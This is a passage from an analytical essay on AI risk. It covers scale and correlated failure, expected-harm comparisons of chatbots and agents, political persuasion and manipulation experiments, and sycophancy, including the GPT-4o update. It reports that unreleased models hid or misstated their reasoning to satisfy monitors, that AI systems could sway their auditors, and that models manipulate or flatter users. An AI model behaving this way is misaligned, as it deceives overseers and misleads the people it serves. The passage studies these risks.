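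Her chatbot and the Antigravity agent would be hard to rank on one scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores persistence as one of twelve dimensions, separately from autonomy, action authority and reversibility. A system without memory scores low, and one with long-term memory scores high. But one high score on any dimension is enough to put a system in the top risk tier. An assistant that only answered questions about the office cafeteria, and remembered who was vegetarian, would therefore be in the same tier as agents that can execute financial transactions without supervision. The rule prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, but it treats long-term memory as a serious danger regardless of what the system remembers.

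Such scores are hard to check against real incidents. Wang and colleagues considered coding their cases for persistence and background execution, but the reports rarely recorded either consistently enough to do so. A product's settings may also be an unreliable guide to its persistence. Wang and colleagues describe ChatGPT addressing users by first names it had inferred from earlier interactions, even when those users had turned memory off.

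## Scale of deployment: small rates across many users

A chatbot with no tools, no memory and little autonomy can still do a lot of harm if it has a billion users, because even a low rate of harm can then affect many people. Those users also all depend on the same model, so one flaw or bad update can affect them all at once, which is known as correlated failure.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

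The best-known figures on small rates across many users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users in a given week who showed each of three signs. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

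| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

These are counts of people who showed signs of distress or attachment, not of people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have had the plan for months, and the reply may have persuaded them to call a helpline. To estimate the harm ChatGPT caused, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

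The last column also assumes that the shares have stayed the same since 2025, although OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. The 1.2 billion may include people who use OpenAI's other products but not ChatGPT.

The three groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. At 1.2 billion users, the total number of people could be from 1.8 million to 4.4 million. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

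Rare conditions are also hard to measure. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, about 360,000 of the 840,000 would be false alarms. The system also misses some real cases, so the true number could be higher than 840,000.

Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2% of them use it for over three hours straight, according to more recent OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is reassuring about typical use, but 2% of a million teenagers would still be 20,000.

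### Correlated failure

If a chatbot has one million users and each has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer on a given day, we would expect 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the failures were independent, the number would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. But a flaw in the model could also give everyone a harmful answer on one day in 1,000 and nobody a harmful answer on the other days. The average would still be 1,000 a day, but the bad day would bring one million harmful answers.

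Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If N users each have a chance p of a harmful answer, and ρ is the correlation between any two users' failures, then

**variance in the number of harmful answers = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]**

With no correlation between users, the standard deviation in this example is about 32 harmful answers a day. A correlation of only 0.01, too weak to notice between any two users, raises it about 100 times, to 3,160.

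Expected harm is the same however the failures are spread out, as long as each one does the same damage, but each may do more damage when many happen at once. Hospitals could probably treat 1,000 extra people a day who had taken the wrong dose of a medicine, but not a million on one day. Correlated errors can also be harder to catch, since a user who asks a friend for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer if the friend consults the same chatbot.

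A gap in a company's monitoring can also affect every user. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and that the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. If the same people had been talking to a thousand separate counseling services, some would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

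Even when a company knows what to look for, human review is hard to scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, if 1.2 billion people each sent ten messages a week, six million of those messages would contain such signs. Spending two minutes reading each one would take 200,000 hours, or a full working week for 5,000 people.

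Releasing an update to a small group first can limit correlated failure, but the group must be large enough to reveal the problem. If an update raised the rate of a serious harm from 0.10% to 0.15% of users, a trial with 10,000 people would produce about 15 cases instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial with a million people would produce about 1,500 cases instead of 1,000, which would be hard to miss, but by then the update would have harmed about 500 extra people.

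A trial also helps only if the company measures the right thing and acts on what it learns. OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite an internal warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

### A chat product and an agent service compared

The formula for expected harm can show when a widely used chatbot is more dangerous than an agent with fewer uses. Anthropic's sample of tool calls supplies some of the numbers for the agent. Take an agent service that makes one million tool calls a week, of which 0.8% are irreversible and 27% have no apparent human involvement. Assume that 1% of calls contain a harmful error, that a person who is involved always catches it, and that people can fully repair any reversible error. That leaves

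**1,000,000 × 1% × 27% × 0.8% = 21.6 errors a week**

that nobody catches or repairs. If each does $1,000 of damage, the expected loss is $21,600 a week.

All the numbers for the chat product are assumptions. The product has 100 million conversations a week, and 0.1% of them contain harmful advice. Readers ignore or catch 95% of that advice. Each remaining case would lose the reader $100, but the reader recovers half of that.

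| Term in the formula | Chat product | Agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week (N) | 100 million conversations | 1 million tool calls |
| Chance of a harmful output or action (p) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share that nobody catches (1 − c) | 5% | 27% |
| Damage from each (S) | $100 | $1,000 |
| Share of damage that nobody repairs (1 − r) | 50% | 0.8% |
| Expected loss per use | 0.25 cents | 2.16 cents |
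| **Expected loss per week** | **$250,000** | **$21,600** |

The agent's expected loss per tool call is almost nine times the chat product's expected loss per conversation, but the chat product's total expected loss is almost twelve times the agent's. The per-use ratio also depends on what counts as one use of the agent. If an agent needs 50 tool calls to finish a task, its expected loss is $1.08 per task, over 400 times the loss per conversation.

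Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the ranking can flip.

| Change | Chat product's weekly loss | Agent service's weekly loss | Greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews any of the agent's calls | $250,000 | $80,000 | Chat |
| The agent's error rate is 5% | $250,000 | $108,000 | Chat |
| Repairs to the agent's reversible errors leave 10% of the damage | $250,000 | $289,440 | Agent |
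| Each of the agent's errors does $20,000 of damage | $250,000 | $432,000 | Agent |
| The agent makes 20 million calls | $250,000 | $432,000 | Agent |
| Chat users catch 99.9% of harmful advice | $5,000 | $21,600 | Agent |

Removing all human review, the change most closely tied to autonomy, still leaves the agent's loss below the chat product's. The loss rises by a factor of 3.7, and it would have to rise by a factor of 11.6 to overtake the chat product's. But this result depends on what share of errors the reviewers had been catching. If they had been catching 99%, removing review would have raised the loss a hundredfold. Removing review may also let the agent work faster. If the service then handled just over three times as many calls, its total loss would exceed the chat product's.

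The first calculation assumed that repairs undo all the damage from reversible errors, which is a particularly weak assumption. PocketOS had a 30-hour crisis even though its hosting company recovered all its data. If more than about 8.5% of the damage from reversible errors remains after repairs, the agent does more harm than the chat product.

The 27% is probably too low, since Claude overcounted human involvement. Multiplying it by the 0.8% also assumes that people review irreversible calls as often as other calls. The agent's expected loss would be zero if they reviewed every irreversible call and $80,000 if they reviewed none.

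### Users or uses?

Agents still have far fewer users than chatbots, but their use is growing quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over two million weekly users for Codex, its coding agent, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million. By September, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had over 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The later figure includes ChatGPT Work, so the two don't give a growth rate. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it.

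One person can therefore account for a very large number of agent actions. Suppose each of those 35 million people had an agent that made 100 tool calls a week, and each of the 1.2 billion had ten chatbot conversations a week. At the original losses per use, the agents would do about $76 million of damage a week and the chatbots $30 million, even though the agents would have only about one thirty-fourth as many users.

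A scale axis should count uses as well as users. User numbers are easier to obtain, and EU law considers them when identifying the most consequential general-purpose models. But they are a better guide to how many people a correlated failure could reach than to a product's total harm.

A company can only partly measure scale before deployment. It can cap the number of people in a trial, but it can't be sure how popular a public product will become. OpenAI had expected to reach one billion users earlier in 2026 than it did, according to US media reports cited by CTV News.

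### Powerful models with few users

Ranking systems by scale would make a company's internal models look very safe, since only its employees use them, but many of those employees fear the models are unsafe. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

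The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how bad the test results were. But Mills also says unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system can affect people outside the company even if it has no public users.

Employees and outside researchers have debated whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. Restricting them would protect the public from bad advice and limit misuse by customers, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a model that its developers can't control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

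In the formula, an internal model may have a small N but a very large S. Even N may be larger than it seems, because a few hundred employees could run many thousands of copies. If they used the model to help build the next public one, a flaw it introduced could later reach a billion people, and the internal model's user count would not reflect that risk.

### Scale multiplies benefits too

A fix to a model can reach all its users as quickly as a flaw can, and no training program for human counselors could change so many conversations so quickly. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on an update to GPT-5, and estimated that it reduced replies falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, including 65% for suicide and self-harm. If 2% of the 1.8 million people in the table had been getting such a reply each week,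 a 65% reduction would have spared about 23,400 of them.

OpenAI measured whether replies met its own standards, not whether users recovered. Those standards are also a matter of judgment, since the clinicians who scored replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. But the improvement seems large enough that some users probably benefited.

If the average conversation with a chatbot does more good than harm, halving the number of conversations would reduce the total harm but reduce the benefits by more. It would make more sense to restrict the uses with the worst balance of harm to benefit, or to lower the rate of harm for everyone, than to let fewer people use the product. Even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm, the result can be unfair, because saving a million people an hour of paperwork doesn't compensate the family of someone whose suicide the same chatbot encouraged.

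### Many small harms and one catastrophe

Comparing a popular chatbot with a dangerous internal model may mean weighing many small harms against a slight chance of an enormous one. The expected-harm formula does this by adding everything up, which can give strange results. If a slow update wasted two seconds for each of 1.2 billion people, the delays would total 76 years, about as long as a human life. Few people would consider that as bad as a death. One explanation is that nobody who loses two seconds has nearly as strong a complaint as someone who dies.

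However, a rare harm can still be severe. If a chatbot contributes to one suicide for every ten million users, it contributes to 120 deaths among 1.2 billion users. Each is as bad for the person who dies as a death in a catastrophe would be, so the objection to adding up trivial harms doesn't apply to these deaths.

A catastrophe may still be worse than the same number of deaths occurring separately. It could destroy the institutions that would otherwise help survivors recover. If it killed everyone, it would also prevent all future lives, though people disagree about how much that adds to the loss. These are reasons to give a catastrophe extra weight, but they aren't evidence of how likely one is.

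The comparison can depend mostly on that probability. A one in 10,000 chance per year of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 120 in the chatbot example, while a one in a billion chance amounts to eight. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, whereas a company can estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies. Bengio and his colleagues would respond that not knowing the probability of extinction is a reason for caution. Others may worry that this reasoning would let any terrible enough scenario outweigh harm to people alive now.

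Companies and governments can often avoid deciding how many of one harm equal another. They can limit the rate of dangerous replies from a widely used chatbot and set separate containment standards for a powerful internal model. But they have to compare the harms when the same money or staff could go to either problem. A safety team with ten researchers, for example, has to decide how many should work on replies to suicidal users and how many on containing the next model.

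## Persuasion by systems that only talk

A chat-only system does harm mainly by changing what people believe and do. Persuasion is any attempt to bring about such a change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses their ability to reason. A chatbot that tells a smoker how much quitting would lower his risk of cancer is using rational persuasion. If it falsely tells him his children will stop loving him unless he quits, it is manipulating him, even if he quits and lives longer as a result.

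Akbulut and her colleagues would call the damage to the smoker's reasoning a process harm. An outcome harm is a change in someone's beliefs or behavior that is bad for them. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harms, for example when a chatbot gives an honest argument for an investment that then fails.

### The reader as the safeguard

The argument that people underrate the risks of chat-only systems goes roughly like this:

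1. The main safeguard in a chat-only system is the person who reads its output and decides what to do.
2. Persuasion works on that person's judgment.
3. So the safeguard is weakest when the system is most persuasive, which may be when people need it most.

A spending limit blocks a payment however good the agent's reasons sound, but a reader has no comparable protection against a convincing argument. In the earlier comparison of a chat product with an agent service, readers caught 95% of harmful advice. If more persuasive wording lowered that to 90%, the chat product's weekly loss would double to $500,000.

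The claim about the main safeguard is only partly right, because developers also train models to refuse some requests, software can filter answers, and readers can ask someone else. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that readers cannot easily tell good arguments from bad ones. If true claims were much more convincing than false ones, a more persuasive chatbot would mostly leave people with better beliefs.

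### Oracles and self-fulfilling forecasts

Researchers worried about question-answering machines long before chatbots were popular. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They imagined one at least as intelligent as a person, running on an isolated computer that its operators could reset. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it might persuade its operators to give it more access. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a powerful system with the wrong values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

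In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) extended the concern to ordinary language models, which don't need superhuman intelligence to mislead people. They challenged the view that systems limited to text can do little serious harm, but considered such systems arguably safer than ones that act directly, and easier to control.

A forecast can influence people even if nobody designed it to. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true chance is 2%. If it is 20% or more, they all rush to withdraw and the bank is certain to fail. Forecasts of 2% and 100% would both be accurate. But if training rewards the oracle for a small squared error, the 100% forecast earns more reward, because its expected squared error is zero and that of the 2% forecast is 0.02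 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A system rewarded only for accuracy could therefore learn to cause bank runs.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem with election forecasts. They propose having the predictor estimate what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything else. For the bank, the answer would be 2%, because no forecast would have frightened the depositors. Their guardrail could also withhold answers likely to sway an election. They would answer more general worries about persuasion by arguing that a predictor without goals has no reason to steer people.

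This seems a good reply for the Scientist AI they propose, but not for today's chatbots, which companies train by rewarding responses that people like. A person could also supply the goal and use a predictor that has no goals of its own to persuade others. For example, a campaign manager could ask it which of twenty messages would win over the most voters, get an honest answer, and send that message.

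In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether such uses could lead to an AI takeover without general intelligence or agency. The essay opens with a world in which taking arguments at face value is a "security vulnerability", and sensible people might ignore clever arguments and consider only who is making them. Kokotajlo thought that persuasion tools would improve slowly and defenses would improve too, so he expected society's collective reasoning to get worse, but not massively, and did not expect AI to drive the world insane.

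### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

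Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which probably differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was to tell the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

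Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to the campaign manager's predictor. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The predictor needed no goal of its own to make the chatbot more persuasive, and people with modest computing resources could run the chatbot.

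Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

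The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. David Rand, a senior author, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model told to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

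### Voters in three countries

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it and rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to Polskie Radio. These effects were roughly four times as large as those of video advertisements tested during the two previous elections.

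Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots changed how warmly voters rated candidates by about ten points on average, Smithsonian Magazine reports. That is a much smaller effect than a ten-point change in the vote. When the researchers asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, about one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their answer, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Some may have changed back before voting.

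Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every bot to stick to the facts. A chatbot could therefore mislead a voter even if its operator wanted it to be honest.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Companies and campaigns already employ human persuaders, so a chatbot's effect matters more if it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Some of the human persuaders were random online workers,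 whose best performers received £10. The others could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
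| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment that included both, while most of the other figures pool several. No individual human did reliably better than the AI. The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

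The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of humans and AI, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, so the claims may not have caused all the persuasion, but it is consistent with the 2025 experiments.

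### From opinions to actions

People might tell a researcher they have changed their minds and then do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to give a name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. People who had talked with a persuasive AI for about seven minutes were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In a second experiment with new strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

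The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Providing information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. A combination of all the strategies did best. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by getting supporters to act, even if it changed few minds. Most experiments measure only opinions, so they are an uncertain guide to behavior.

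In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to donate more to charity than professional canvassers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had talked with the AI, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. These results are among the closest to field evidence because people gave away real money, but the stakes were tiny and the participants were in a paid study.

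### Do readers catch false claims?

The 2026 experiments also tested whether participants notice when a chatbot misleads them. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with a change of opinion.

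This is good evidence for the assumption missing from the original argument. Readers did not seem especially vulnerable to falsehoods, but they barely distinguished them from truths. The share of harmful outputs that people catch would then be close to zero for false claims they cannot check independently. However, participants had little reason to check claims about public policy in the middle of a chat, whereas someone deciding whether to have surgery might try much harder.

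The results also suggest that accurate persuasive AI could do a lot of good, because an AI that could present dozens of true and relevant facts might leave people better informed than a human campaigner would. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If readers can't tell which models are accurate, the outcome depends largely on the companies that train them and the people who deploy them.

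### Testing for manipulation

Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation as well as persuasion. Across nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The rest talked with Gemini, which was secretly instructed to promote one option. For half of these people, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and for the other half it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information.

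In the public policy conversations, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. The higher rate made no detectable difference to what people believed or did on this topic. Both versions outperformed the flip cards on three of four measures.

People changed their beliefs and behavior less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more when it tried to make people doubt their surroundings or attacked other groups. These correlations may not show what the tactics caused, because a model might use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting.

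Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the flip cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer that tested a model only on British voters could therefore learn little about how it would influence Indian investors.

Akbulut and her colleagues could not ethically cause the harms they were worried about, so they used fictitious supplements and investment funds and explained everything to participants afterward. They also counted any change in the direction Gemini was promoting as a success, whether manipulation or ordinary argument produced it. The tests show that Gemini could manipulate people and could change their choices, but they don't show that its manipulation left anyone worse off.

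### The sceptics' case

The participants in all these experiments were paid. Those in the contests between AI and humans typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, which few people would do with a campaign's chatbot in their free time. Vargiu and Nai note that outside an experiment, people can often choose whether to talk with a persuasive AI, and many other messages compete for their attention. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but they had agreed to listen.

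The advantage of conversation over ordinary messages is also disputed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for tailored messages fits the small effect of personalization in the UK experiments, but the result for interactive messages does not fit the UK finding that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The difference may come from the models, the issues or how the bots conducted the conversation.

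Effects also fade, though a donation or vote made before they do can't be taken back. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American voting experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

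A rough calculation shows why the sceptics may be right about elections. Suppose a campaign's bot talks with 50,000 opposing voters in an election with a million votes. If one in 25 switches sides, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. If only a third of those switches last until election day, the change is about 0.13 points. If the other campaign uses an equally good bot on as many people, the effects may roughly cancel out. A change of 0.13 points could decide a very close race, but most races aren't that close.

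The objections are weaker when the persuader is a general-purpose assistant that people already use, sometimes to ask about politics. They have chosen the assistant and may trust it more than a campaign. If it consistently favored one side, no rival bot would be in the conversation to argue back. Repeated conversations might also renew the persuasive effect before it faded, although nobody has shown this in a long experiment.

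### What autonomy adds to persuasion

A chat-only system has to wait for someone to start a conversation, but an agent with a messaging account and a list of phone numbers can text people first. To reach 50,000 voters, a campaign could have the agent text 500,000 people and hope that a tenth reply. The agent could look for people who seem undecided, follow up with those who stop answering, and message people again just before the election so that the effect has less time to fade. It could also record which messages worked and use them more often.

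These abilities might matter more than better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The agent would mainly increase the number of conversations, and the chance that each one does harm might stay the same.

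Much of this extra reach comes from affordances, namely the phone numbers and a way to send messages. Having a volunteer press "send" on each text would reduce the agent's autonomy but do little to protect voters, because the volunteer wants the campaign to succeed.

Human review would make more difference if the reviewers had to check each claim. If each of the 50,000 conversations contained six AI messages of 294 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need over 6,000 hours just to read them. The delay might also make the bot less persuasive, since its advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write shorter messages at human speed. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much a delay alone would help.

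Persuasion can also weaken the review of agents that do other kinds of work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

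## Sycophancy and dependence in chat-only systems

In the persuasion experiments, someone told the chatbot which position to argue for, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user. Suppose a man stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday, and he asks a chatbot whether he was right. If it praises him for standing up for himself, he may become less likely to call her, even though it hasn't changed his mind.

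He is also unlikely to catch the error, because he got the answer he hoped for. In the formula for expected harm, sycophancy can therefore raise p, the chance that a reply is harmful, and lower c, the share of harmful replies that people catch. If he comes to rely on the chatbot instead of his friends, N rises too, and fewer people are around to tell him he is wrong.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

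Companies train chatbots in stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

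Companies can learn what users like by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or asking people to choose between two responses. They often also train a preference model, which predicts these judgments so that a person doesn't have to rate every response. This is a problem if people rate agreement more highly than it deserves, which they may do sincerely. For example, a man might rate a reply that agrees with him about his sister seconds after reading it, but not regret losing touch with her until years later, and the company never learns about that regret.

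An invented example shows how little it can take. Suppose training gives each reply a score:

**score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval**

Here, w is the weight on accuracy. An honest reply to the man gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weight on accuracy (w) | Score of honest reply | Score of flattering reply | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
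| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Honesty |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.71 | Flattery |

The flattering reply wins the comparison whenever w is below one third, even though nobody meant to reward flattery. Because training repeats the comparison over many prompts, a small advantage can become a general tendency to flatter.

Ratings from real users partly support this account. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

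However, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups. If the model had favored harmful replies, its choices would have become worse as the groups grew, but they became neither much worse nor much better. Training a model to win approval can therefore encourage sycophancy, but how strongly depends on what else the company rewards.

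### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this would mean lowering w.

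Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company monitored early use and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

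Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

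The trial with users was a poor check because it relied on user approval, which had also been used in training. If that training had pushed the model toward flattery, the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings looked good.

We don't know how much harm the update did. OpenAI hasn't said how many people acted on a sycophantic reply during those few days, and its explanation of the cause is an early assessment, not the result of testing each change separately. But the case shows that one company, by changing its training, could make a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users noticeably more sycophantic within a weekend without changing the chatbot's autonomy.

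### Does sycophantic advice change what people do?

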